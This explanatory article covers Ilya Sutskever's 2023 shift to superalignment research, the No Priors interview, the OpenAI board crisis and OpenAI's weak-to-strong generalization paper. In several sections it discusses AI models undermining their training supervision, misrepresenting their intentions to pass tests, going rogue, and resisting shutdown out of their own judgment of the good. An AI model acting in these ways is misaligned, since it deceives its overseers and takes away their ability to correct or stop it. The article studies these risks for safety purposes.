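# Ilya Sutskever's 2023 No Priors interview and his turn to superalignment

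## How did Sutskever come to work on superalignment?

Ilya Sutskever is a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and was its chief scientist until 2024. For most of his career he did capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems able to do more. In July 2023 he became co-leader of a new OpenAI team, Superalignment, which was set up to find a way to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people do what their makers intend. On 2 November that year the podcast No Priors released an interview in which he discussed this work. Fifteen days later, he and other board members voted out OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

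Sutskever comes from Nizhny Novgorod in Russia and grew up mostly in Jerusalem, according to U of T Magazine's *Heard It Through the AI*. He took his doctorate at the University of Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton. In 2012 he, Hinton and fellow student Alex Krizhevsky built AlexNet, a neural network that recognises what is in a photograph. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, by adjusting a great many numbers, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. They trained AlexNet on a million images and beat every existing method by a wide margin, according to the University of Toronto's *This U of T alum is leading AI research*. Google bought the trio's start-up in 2013 and Sutskever went with it. The next year he, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le published their work on sequence-to-sequence learning, in which one network reads a sentence and a second uses it to write a new one,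 such as a translation. He left in 2015 to help found OpenAI, and the Computer History Museum counts him among the architects of the GPT models, the language models that ChatGPT runs on.

### Alignment and the limits of human supervision

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals or values its makers intend. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work, though there is no sharp cutoff. OpenAI defines it as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, as quoted in the Australian Book Review. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that the term was ambiguous and that an average college undergraduate would qualify. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual work.

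In 2023 OpenAI aligned its chatbots largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People first rate or compare a model's answers. Developers use those ratings to train a second program, the reward function, to predict which answers people will approve of. The model then produces many new answers, the reward function scores them, and training makes the model more likely to give answers that score well. Everything after the rating step runs automatically, so human judgement enters only at the start, as Sutskever pointed out to Patel.

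The procedure therefore depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Someone who cannot follow a long proof or a large computer program will approve of whatever looks right, and the reward function will learn to reward answers that look right. Raters of a superintelligence would normally be in this position. In a footnote to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the post that launched the new team, Sutskever and his co-leader Jan Leike also warned that future models might detect and undermine the supervision they receive in training, which they said models could not yet do.

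The severity of this problem depends partly on how far people's ability to check an AI's work lags behind the AI's ability to do it. People can often judge work they couldn't have produced. A weak chess player, for example, can see that a grandmaster has won. But nobody knows how far this ability extends, and in 2023 there was no superintelligence to test it on.

### What he said before the team existed

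The dates do not support the story that Sutskever, a builder of powerful AI, suddenly became afraid of it in 2023.

On the same day as the No Priors episode, The Guardian released a short film in which Sutskever compares how AGIs might treat people to how people treat animals. People are fond of animals, he says, but when they want a highway between two cities, they don't ask the animals' permission. He expected the same relationship, by default, between people and AGIs that act on their own behalf. The film intersperses his remarks with news clips about ChatGPT and the 2023 call for a pause in AI development, so viewers would naturally assume he was commenting on that year's events.

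Sutskever's comparison with animals in the Guardian film dates from 2019 at the latest, before GPT-3 and three years before ChatGPT. The magazine Take One describes the same comparison in its review of Tonje Hessen Schei's documentary *iHuman*, including the point that nobody will consult us about infrastructure. According to IDFA's *iHuman* (2019), the documentary had its world premiere at the Amsterdam festival that year. Elsewhere in the Guardian film, Sutskever says that natural selection would favour AGIs that put their own survival first, and that a race between teams would leave each of them less time to make its system care about people. Those remarks probably come from the same period, though the review confirms only the one about animals.

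There are also signs that Sutskever was involved in practical alignment work before 2023. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced in a blog post, *OpenAI!*, that he was taking a year's leave from the University of Texas to study the theory of alignment at OpenAI, and named Sutskever, Leike and John Schulman as people he would work with. This places Sutskever among the people working on alignment a year before Superalignment, though one line in a blog post doesn't show how much time he spent on it.

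When Patel interviewed Sutskever in the spring of 2023, capabilities still took up most of the conversation. They discussed alignment for about five minutes of an interview that runs past forty, and spent much of the rest on data, hardware, cost and what would come after the current models. Sutskever thought OpenAI had a pretty good set of ideas for aligning models at the current level, but he would not underestimate the difficulty of aligning models smarter than people, which might be "capable of misrepresenting their intentions". Such a model could pass a behavioural test because it had worked out what the testers wanted to see.

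Sutskever doubted that anyone would find a single mathematical definition of alignment, so he proposed combining several imperfect checks. He thought developers should use a lot of computing power to look for cases where a model's behaviour departs from what they tried to teach it, and should also use another network to examine the model's internals. He expected eventual success to come from having a small, well-understood network study a large one that nobody understands. He also wanted the degree of alignment to grow faster than the models' capabilities, which is a demanding condition because a company could then safely advance only as fast as its safety research allowed.

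The next statement is a conversation with the investor Sven Strohband, which appeared on 17 July 2023, after the Superalignment launch, but was probably recorded around 23 May, some six weeks before the team was announced. In it, Sutskever refers to a letter that OpenAI had posted "yesterday", proposing an international organisation to set standards for very capable systems. That is the main proposal of OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman, Greg Brockman and Sutskever signed on 22 May and which calls for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. An annotated transcript, *Ilya Sutskever's thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)* (2023), dates the recording after 6 July on the ground that Sutskever mentions the launch post, but that post contains no such proposal.

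He told Strohband that worry about today's tools was valid but "not where I allocate my concern". He had three concerns about systems perhaps a decade away. The first was alignment, which he compared to building a nuclear reactor that will not melt down even if an earthquake or a truck hits it. The second was the people in charge, because a superintelligence that obeys its owners is only as safe as their interests. Here he hoped the superintelligence would help with the problems it had created. The third was that, even with both of those solved, natural selection would still act on ideas and organisations, so a good arrangement might not last. He had no real solution to that but mentioned, without committing himself, that people might choose to become part AI.

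The transcript's annotator noticed that little of this is about control. Sutskever used the reactor analogy for the narrow task of preventing a catastrophe. Beyond that, he described something closer to collaboration, though the new team's official language was rather different.

### The Superalignment announcement

OpenAI launched the superalignment team on 5 July 2023 with the stated aim of solving the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. The company said success would require evidence and arguments that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers. Leike and Sutskever wrote that superintelligence seemed far off but could arrive within the decade. They focused on superintelligence rather than AGI because they were unsure how fast the technology would move and preferred to prepare for the harder case.

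The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good as a person at alignment research, and run it on vast amounts of computing power to help align its more capable successors. Leike explained in a podcast interview after the launch that nobody knows how to align a system vastly smarter than people, but perhaps people only have to align the next model, a much easier problem.

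Everything then hangs on the first automated researcher, and OpenAI set out how it meant to make that one trustworthy:

- For training, AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge alone, an approach that researchers call scalable oversight. The team would also study how a model carries over what it learns under supervision to tasks that nobody can supervise.
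- To check the result, the team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the network.
- As a test of the whole procedure, it would train misaligned models on purpose and see whether its methods caught the worst of them.

Much of this resembles what Sutskever had told Patel in March, including the adversarial search and the use of one network to inspect another. But he was not necessarily the plan's main inventor, since Leike was already OpenAI's head of alignment and members of his existing team moved to the new one. A commenter under the Strohband transcript believed that most of the technical content predated Sutskever's arrival as co-leader. The commenter also thought the plan was detailed but unrealistic, because it had little chance of working on an AI that improves itself, which is when people would need it most. This objection has some merit, because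 a subtly misaligned automated researcher could pass its faults on to the systems it helps to align, while the people watching became less and less able to notice. OpenAI's answer to that danger was the deliberately misaligned models, which are a sensible test but can only show that the methods catch the kinds of misalignment somebody thought to build.

OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over the next four years. This meant 20% of what the company held in July 2023, so later purchases did not count. OpenAI did not specify how much the team would get in any given year, and Fortune (2024) reported that the team never received anything close to the promised amount.

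The post was also a recruiting notice. Leike and Sutskever called superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and urged successful researchers who had never worked on it to switch to it. Sutskever was their most prominent example of such a switch. OpenAI announced that he had made alignment his "core research focus".

### Autumn 2023

Over the following months, Sutskever described the work in his own, less technical terms. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a profile in TIME's 2023 list of influential people in AI, he said that a human baby was the one existing case of a less intelligent being getting much smarter ones to act in its interest. He wanted to know how parents come to care so much, a process he called imprinting, and hoped to produce something like it in AI systems before they became too clever to understand. The analogy shows that such a relationship can exist but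 gives little guidance on building one, since evolution had a very long time to shape parents and engineers would have to get the result by training.

On 17 October he recorded a TED talk, according to TED's description, which the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Exciting, Perilous Journey Toward AGI* reproduces. In *The Exciting, Perilous Journey Toward AGI*, Sutskever said that an AGI might "want to go rogue", that OpenAI was doing research so that it never would, and that he was working on this himself. As with the babies, he described the task as shaping what the AI wants.

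Most of the talk, though, was about why he felt hopeful. As AI improves, he argued, companies and governments will see how dramatic it is going to be and start to cooperate out of self-interest. His two examples were the Frontier Model Forum, a new industry body, and OpenAI's five-year-old promise to stop competing with, and start helping, another company that got far ahead near AGI. Neither had yet faced a real test. A company that thinks it is about to win also has a self-interested reason to keep going, and this is the race he had described in the older footage. TED released the video during the board crisis, the five days in November between Altman's removal and his return.

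Sutskever described his own work most plainly in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 26 October. As Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune, he said his new priority was to prevent a superintelligence from going rogue, and he thought superintelligence might be possible within ten years. The interviewer was not wholly persuaded, and remarks in *Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI’s chief scientist, on his hopes and fears*, an extract on the Michael Dukakis Institute's site, that with a technology that does not exist "you can say whatever you want about it".

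### What changed in 2023

Sutskever's basic belief, that AGI could disregard people unless its makers gave it the right goals, was at least four years old by then. If any of his beliefs changed, it was probably his view of the race between companies, which is much more hopeful in the TED talk than in the film. But becoming more hopeful would be an odd motive for taking up safety work.

His expected timing is harder to judge. In March he declined to give Patel a number for AGI. In May he put his name to a statement that AI might exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years, and in July to one that superintelligence could arrive "this decade". Both statements describe possibilities rather than forecasts, and both come from company documents with more than one author. In the older footage he was already saying that AGI might come soon enough to take seriously. His confidence in that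 view may have changed. He told Patel that progress since 2015 was roughly what he had expected, then qualified this by saying that he had made aggressive predictions in 2016 or 2017 but perhaps "believed them only 50% on the inside". A researcher who half believed a prediction and then saw GPT-4 could well change his plans without learning anything new about the danger. This is a guess at his reasoning, but it fits what he said better than a sudden fright does.

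The change in his daily work is much better documented. The journalist Karen Hao, whose book *Empire of AI* draws on interviews with about 90 current and former OpenAI employees, reported in The Atlantic that he had gone from mostly capabilities research to spending half his time on safety by the summer of 2023. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes the passage. According to Fortune (2025), which drew on the same book, he also told his team about a bunker for when AGI arrived and said going in would be optional. Half his time is much less than "core research focus" might suggest. He remained chief scientist throughout, so he shared responsibility for making OpenAI's models more capable while he looked for a way to keep their successors safe.

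## What did he say on No Priors?

No Priors' *What is Digital Life?* (2023) lasts 42 minutes and is episode 39 of the series, according to AIPressRoom's *No Priors Ep. 39*. The hosts, Sarah Guo and Elad Gil, invest in technology start-ups. The podcast's notes list the topics and their timings but not Sutskever's answers. This account relies on those notes and his other statements from 2023, not on the recording, so it can report what he discussed but not how he put it.

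The conversation began with early neural network research, then turned to OpenAI's origins. Elon Musk, who recruited Sutskever from Google, had wanted a nonprofit counterweight to that company, according to Mollman. By 2023 OpenAI had a capped-profit structure, in which a nonprofit controlled a company that limited investors' returns. The conversation then moved to scale, reliability and the emergent behaviours of GPT models, which are abilities that models develop without being specifically trained for them. The notes also list token scarcity. Language models learn from text cut into fragments called tokens, and developers worried about running out of good text. Guo and Gil then spent about six minutes discussing open source with him, which in AI means releasing models that anyone can download and modify.

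Superalignment comes up only after 33 minutes and takes up about six. The last three minutes are about what speeds up or slows down progress. The superalignment part is barely longer than the alignment part of his interview with Patel in March, so becoming co-leader of a safety team had hardly changed how much of a long interview went to safety. But the hosts chose most of the questions, and as investors in AI companies they naturally wanted to hear what the next models will do.

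### Digital life

The episode's title refers to digital life, but the topic takes up only about two minutes, between a comparison of AI with biological intelligence and the part on superalignment. The notes include the question of how to define digital life but not his answer. His older remarks suggest that autonomy would be a large part of his definition, though he may have given Guo and Gil a different one. In the Guardian film he worried about AGIs that act on their own behalf, and he thought natural selection would favour those that put their own survival first. By that standard, the ChatGPT of 2023 would not count as digital life, since it waited for a question, answered it and stopped. A system that pursued its own projects for months and took steps to keep itself running would come closer, even without a body or metabolism.

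An AI that resists being switched off is dangerous whether or not it is really alive, so the case for safety research doesn't depend on that question. Calling it alive could still affect what people ask of it. People expect a tool to do as it is told, but a living thing can be friendly or hostile toward them. That may be why the conversation went straight from digital life to what the notes call "pro human AI".

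### Why start before superintelligence exists?

The notes say that Sutskever gave "his argument for working on AI safety now". His and OpenAI's other statements from that year contain the parts of such an argument:

1. AI far smarter than people may arrive soon. Sutskever thought it was possible within ten years.
2. It would be powerful enough to do enormous harm. The Superalignment announcement, which Mollman quotes, warned of "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction".
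3. People will not be able to understand such a system, so they have to shape its attitude toward them before it gets that far. Sutskever told TIME that by then the imprinting must be "very strong".
4. Nobody knows how to do this yet, and finding out will take years. OpenAI gave its team four.

If all of this is right, the work has to begin before there is a superintelligence to work on.

The argument holds even if superintelligence is unlikely within ten years, as long as nobody can rule it out. OpenAI could delay the research only if it trusted its estimates of when superintelligence would arrive and how long the research would take. If those were exactly ten years and four years, for example, it could wait six years before starting. Starting too early would waste some money and researchers' time, but starting too late could be impossible to fix.

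A more serious doubt is whether such early work would be useful. TIME reported that Sutskever's project ran in parallel with OpenAI's research on aligning existing and near-future systems but was separate from it. Yet the team could experiment only on existing models. Its results would matter for superintelligence only if they carried over to far more capable systems, and a method that works on a model people can supervise may fail on one they can't. Waiting for better models would make the experiments more realistic but leave less time to act on the results.

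The deadline is also vaguer than it sounds. Sutskever wanted the imprinting finished before AI became too clever to understand, but researchers in 2023 already couldn't explain how GPT-4 produced most of its answers. He presumably meant that it should be finished while people could still judge most of what the models did. People could still do that in 2023, but nobody could say for how much longer.

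### Caring about people and following their intent

Sutskever had told TIME that he wanted AI systems to "feel toward us the way we feel toward our babies". A commenter under *Ilya Sutskever’s thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*, the annotated transcript of his conversation with Strohband, noticed that he kept returning to this idea in interviews that year. He probably meant something similar by "pro-human" on No Priors.

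OpenAI's official aim was different. *Digital Life & Superalignment*, Digital Rosh's short post about the episode, describes it as getting AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intent. The post also describes superalignment as research on aligning AI with human values and preventing it from causing harm, and does not distinguish between these goals. They often lead to the same behavior. If someone asks for a cure for malaria, an obedient AI and a caring one will both look for it.

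An AI that follows its operator's intent and an AI that cares about people will act differently when the operator wants something that harms people. If a head of government tells a superintelligence to find and silence every critic, the first will do it and the second will refuse. Sutskever had a reason to want more than obedience, since one of his three concerns in the Strohband conversation was the people in charge.

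But a caring AI can also fail the official test, and that failure could be just as serious. Suppose its operators decide to switch it off when it is close to that malaria cure. An AI that follows their intent lets them, but one that cares about people might resist because it expects more people to die if it is shut down. It might be right, but if it were wrong, or if its idea of what is good for people were slightly off, its operators could no longer correct it.

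The comparison with babies is less reassuring on this point than Sutskever seems to have intended. He complained that people like animals but still build highways without asking them. Parents love their babies and also decide nearly everything for them without asking. A superintelligence with a parent's attitude would probably take much more care over where the highway went, but people still wouldn't get a vote. Parents also expect their children to grow up and take over their own lives, whereas people would have no obvious way of reaching the level of a superintelligence unless they became part AI.

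The annotator of the Strohband transcript liked Sutskever's collaborative approach but had a related worry. Sutskever had imagined a future in which no one wants to use superintelligence very destructively. The annotator thought this implied a rather radical reshaping of the world and its inhabitants, and wondered whether that would go well. An AI could do this out of concern for people.

### How would anyone build it, or check it?

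Anyone building a caring AI first has to decide what caring involves. What people want often conflicts with what is good for them, and one person's interests conflict with another's, so telling an AI to care about people leaves most of the hard decisions open. Sutskever's talk of imprinting doesn't resolve any of them, and training on human ratings could produce a model that only sounds kind. The commenter who noticed the parental theme treated how to achieve such care as an open question.

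Another commenter on the same transcript pointed out that Leike, the team's other leader, had blogged about a version of coherent extrapolated volition. This is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. That is a better-defined target than affection, but someone would still have to decide how to work out what those wiser people would want, and what to do if they disagreed.

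Checking the result looks harder still. Developers can test whether an AI followed an instruction by asking the person who gave it, at least for tasks that the person understands. They can't test whether it cares about people that way, because as long as pretending served its goals, a system that only pretended to care would behave like one that really did. The difference might be visible inside the network, and the Superalignment plan included a search for warning signs there. But finding no sign of deception doesn't establish that the system cares about anyone.

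The notes list a chapter called "Super Alignment & Creating Pro Human AI", so Sutskever probably discussed how to build a caring AI on the podcast. They don't include what he said, and no chapter title mentions checking the result, so it is unclear whether he had an answer to either problem. Elsewhere in 2023, he gave Patel a partial answer about checking, which was to combine several imperfect methods. He had little to say about how to specify the caring attitude beyond the analogy with parents.

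The notes also don't mention his own change of work. They introduce him as someone who "leads research at OpenAI" and co-leads Superalignment, and they preview a general argument for doing safety research now. He may have said something more personal in the conversation itself. His clearest known statement that his priorities had changed appeared in MIT Technology Review a week earlier.

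## How were his remarks read after the board crisis and his departure?

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, made the decision and also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board. Sutskever gave Altman the news himself. When others called the dismissal a coup, he replied that the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission, which is to build AGI that benefits everyone.

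Most employees sided with Altman. By Monday more than 500 of about 700 had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the whole board resigned. Hetzner and Ivanova reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (2023) that Sutskever signed it too, in effect demanding his own resignation. He wrote on X the same day, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." On 21 November the company agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever gave up his board seat and posted that no sentence in any language could convey how happy he was.

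The board did not say what Altman had been less than candid about, so people outside the company looked for a reason in what they knew of Sutskever. In November 2023, that was mostly his concern about superintelligence.

### Fear of the technology

Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that AI safety was central to the dispute. They said Sutskever and Altman disagreed about how quickly to commercialise AI products and how to reduce possible harm to the public. Mollman repeated this in Fortune the day after the firing, alongside Sutskever's remarks to MIT Technology Review and the warning about human extinction in the Superalignment announcement. Hetzner and Ivanova added that the disagreement had reached a crisis point at OpenAI's first developer conference earlier that month.

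Bloomberg's sources described an argument about products that OpenAI was selling in 2023, whereas Sutskever's public statements concerned systems that did not exist. He had told Strohband in the spring that worry about current tools was valid but that his own concern lay elsewhere. He may well have had both worries, but his interviews about superintelligence are not evidence that he wanted to slow down the sale of chatbots.

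A more dramatic reading appeared within the week, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who usually ridicules people who fear AI, asked on X what Sutskever had seen. Musk replied that something had scared Sutskever enough to make him want to fire Altman, and asked what it was. A possible answer was already circulating, as Mollman recounted in *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever* (2023). Reuters had just reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board to warn it about a powerful new AI. OpenAI then told its staff about a project called Q*, acknowledging that it existed. Q* reportedly did well on basic mathematical tests, and some employees thought it might be a breakthrough towards AGI.

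But Musk and Andreessen were asking a question, and offered no evidence that Sutskever had seen anything frightening. Musk also owned a competing AI company. Mollman's account does not connect Sutskever with the letter.

Geoffrey Hinton, Sutskever's former doctoral supervisor, was in a better position to know his state of mind. Hinton was one of two people who told Hao that by the summer of 2023 Sutskever believed AGI was imminent, according to the passages of her article that Slashdot quotes. Their accounts are good evidence that Sutskever felt more urgency than before, but they don't explain why he would want a different chief executive.

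### The memo about Altman

Much better evidence about the vote became public through Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the company's nonprofit purpose. His lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* describes a 52-page memo that he had written at the request of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo. On its first page, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He testified that he had considered "termination" the appropriate action. He sent the memo only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he learned of them.

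The complaints in the deposition are mostly about management. Sutskever wrote that Altman had told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Dario Amodei, who now leads the rival company Anthropic, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. He also alleged subtle retaliation against Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, after she gave Altman critical feedback. Sutskever listed himself among the people Altman had undermined, so his complaints were partly personal.

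The strongest evidence against Musk's theory is that Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, since November 2022 or earlier. Superalignment was then at least seven months away and the developer conference a year away. A discovery in the autumn of 2023 might have strengthened his resolve but cannot have given him the idea. Sutskever explained the timing by saying he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which a run of departures eventually brought about.

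He repeated the main points at the trial in May 2026. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes him as spending a year collecting evidence, which is probably too strong. In the deposition he said only that he had considered the removal for that long, and that he collected the screenshots after the independent directors asked for them.

The memo is weaker evidence of what Altman did. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever didn't check her accounts with the other people he named. For example, he wrote that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after a conversation with a colleague, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He testified that it hadn't occurred to him, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".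 He also said he fully believed Murati at the time, so the accusations could have been his real reasons for acting even if they were mistaken.

Sutskever's credibility also matters. By the time of the trial, his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, so accusing its chief executive of lying did not serve his financial interests. His memory was poor on many points two years later, but he wrote the memo before the firing, when he could not have known how the episode would end.

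Other witnesses gave similar reasons. Toner testified that the board acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than any one event, Fortune (2026) reported. The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, and the board's discussions began partly because Sutskever confided in Toner. Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Because so much of the memo came from Murati, her testimony shows that she stood by her complaints but does not independently support them. The jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman had been dishonest.

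OpenAI's own inquiry had reached much the same conclusion about the directors' motives two years earlier. The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the board dismissed Altman because of a loss of trust, not because of concerns about product safety or security, or the pace of development. It also concluded that the board had acted within its powers but hastily and without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

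OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, and announced its full confidence in Altman at the same time. Some of the former directors continued to connect the firing with safety. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reported that OpenAI's new board used the WilmerHale findings to answer them in The Economist in May 2024. Still, OpenAI's inquiry supports the narrower claim that the directors who fired Altman no longer trusted him.

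### Distrust because of safety

Sutskever could have acted out of both distrust of Altman and fear of AI, and Hao's sources connect the two directly. They said that by mid-2023 he thought Altman's behaviour was slowing research and making it nearly impossible to reach sound decisions about AI safety. Before the firing, Sutskever told three directors that Altman wasn't "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". On this account, Altman's alleged dishonesty would have troubled Sutskever at any company, but it mattered far more at one that expected to build AGI.

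One item in the memo links honesty and safety. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed models before release, and Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's opinion on the board in connection with GPT-4 Turbo. This is one of the memo's weaker items. According to the deposition transcript, Sutskever did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to, and admitted that he had only thought he knew.

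The directors had other grounds for similar concern. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives two examples. In the winter of 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint safety body had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. He also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without that body's approval. The article lists these among several complaints, including one about who owned an investment fund. A board that cannot rely on what its chief executive tells it about safety reviews cannot supervise safety, even if none of the products turns out to be dangerous. WilmerHale's finding about "product safety" does not rule out that concern.

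Sutskever's testimony partly supports Hao's account. Reuters reported that at the trial he described Altman's behaviour as "not conducive to any grand goal", and he counted building AGI safely among those goals. But the remark was brief and came long after the event, and most of what Hao reports about his private thinking comes from people she does not name. Distrust is therefore well documented as his motive. Safety plausibly played a part in it, but how large a part is much harder to measure.

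There is less evidence that he mainly wanted OpenAI to slow down. Hao's sources say he complained that Altman was holding research back, which would be a strange complaint if he thought research was moving too fast. His conduct during the crisis also suggests that slowing down was not his main aim. On the weekend after the firing, the remaining directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI researchers who stressed safety, would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were far more open to it. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner answered that this could be consistent with its mission, but Sutskever testified that he thought at the time that it definitely was not.

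He seems to have wanted the same company with a different chief executive, which would explain his change of heart. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman, and once they threatened to leave, the choice was between bringing Altman back and having no OpenAI. Hao reports that he then pleaded with the other directors to reconsider.

### His departure and the end of Superalignment

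Sutskever never went back to work after Altman's return, although he did not formally leave until May 2024. According to some reports, he led Superalignment remotely until then. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites sources who said he had no access to the team's work after November and no part in directing it. He had therefore actively co-led the team for less than five months, and the No Priors episode appeared near the end of that period.

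Leike resigned within days of Sutskever and gave his reasons on X. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. At least six other safety researchers had left the company in the preceding months. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had gradually lost trust in the ability of OpenAI's leaders to handle AGI responsibly.

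Sutskever gave a different explanation. He testified in 2025 that he had "a big new vision" and that it felt more suitable for a new company, Safe Superintelligence, which he co-founded the month after he left. He did not mention computing power or safety culture. Only Leike described his own resignation as a protest, though many people took both resignations as a joint protest. Sutskever may have had complaints that he kept to himself. At the time, departing OpenAI employees risked losing their shares if they did not sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Altman said he had not known about this rule and promised to change it.

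Accounts from about half a dozen people familiar with the team support Leike's complaint about computing power. They told Kahn that OpenAI had not kept its 20% pledge. The team got a much smaller amount through the company's normal quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, usually told the team, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. Murati had also supplied most of the material for Sutskever's memo, so her role in these decisions makes it hard to divide OpenAI into a safety camp that opposed Altman and a commercial camp that backed him.

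OpenAI had left the pledge vague. One source said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until a large final allocation. Under the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise in May 2024, but it could hardly keep it once there was no team to receive the computing power.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five said it got worse after the board crisis, and sources also said that Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. If they are right, the failed attempt to remove Altman seriously damaged the safety research that Sutskever was supposed to be leading. Another source said the team had been short from the beginning, in which case Sutskever already lacked enough computing power when he promoted the work that autumn. Both accounts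 could be partly true, since the team may have started with too little and later received even less.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about the pledge. Altman and Brockman had replied to Leike on X, thanking him and agreeing that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They put much more weight on testing the models OpenAI was then developing than on theoretical methods for future ones. This was a real disagreement about research, and also a retreat from Superalignment's purpose, which was to prepare for systems that nobody could yet test.

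Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had folded the researchers into its wider research arm instead of keeping them apart. This has some merit, because safety researchers who work beside the people building a model can affect it earlier. But they may also find it harder to keep their time and computing power from being diverted to the next product. Holmes was open to the change but thought critics had good reason to doubt that safety would get enough priority.

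### Listening again with hindsight

The podcast played very little part in these arguments. Mollman cited MIT Technology Review and the July announcement, Hao relied on interviews with employees, and the lawyers asked about a memo. The No Priors interview would have been weak evidence that Sutskever was frightened and about to act, since so little of it was about superalignment.

Sutskever's discussion of digital life and his argument for starting safety work right away both fit what he had been saying for months. Listeners who know what he did fifteen days after the episode can easily hear the first as a clue about Q* and the second as a complaint about Altman, but the episode notes contain no sign of either.

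Sutskever's remark to Strohband about the people in charge of a superintelligence is harder to interpret. He could have had Altman in mind, since he made it in the spring of 2023, when by his own later account he had already been thinking about removing Altman for some time. But he had also just put his name to OpenAI's proposal for an international regulator alongside Altman, and the worry applies to whoever controls such a system. In the 2025 deposition he still expressed it in general terms, saying that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will probably be good at wielding power and that choosing among such people will be like choosing between politicians.

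In his October 2023 TED talk, Sutskever cited OpenAI's promise to help a competitor as a reason for hope, even though he wanted Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gone at the time. His silence about Altman on No Priors therefore doesn't show that he was content.

It would also be a mistake to conclude from the memo that his talk of safety was cover for an office dispute. He was warning about AGI years before the memo, and he kept working on safe superintelligence after he had left the company and Altman.

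## What became of the research aim he described?

The Superalignment team's main paper came out in December 2023, the month after the board crisis. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked how people could supervise a model whose work they cannot judge. Sutskever is one of the twelve authors, but he and Leike are the only two not marked as primary authors. The paper is therefore better evidence of his team's work than of his own.

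### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns and colleagues used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the superintelligence. The experiment had three steps:

1. They trained the small model on a task using the correct answers, then had it label new examples. It made mistakes, as people supervising a superintelligence would.
2. They trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. This model is the student.
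3. They trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do.

A student that only copied its supervisor would score no better than the supervisor. The researchers hoped for more because a large model learns a great deal from text before this training starts. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably has some idea whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor's labels then only need to show the model what the question is, and it can answer from its own knowledge. The researchers call it weak-to-strong generalization when the student outperforms its supervisor.

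They measured success by the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the small model answers 60% of test questions correctly and the large model reaches 90% when trained on correct answers. A student that scores 75% has gained 15 of the 30 possible points, or 50% of the gap. The measure doesn't show how large the gap is. If the small model scored 88% and the ceiling were still 90%, a one-point gain would also count as 50%.

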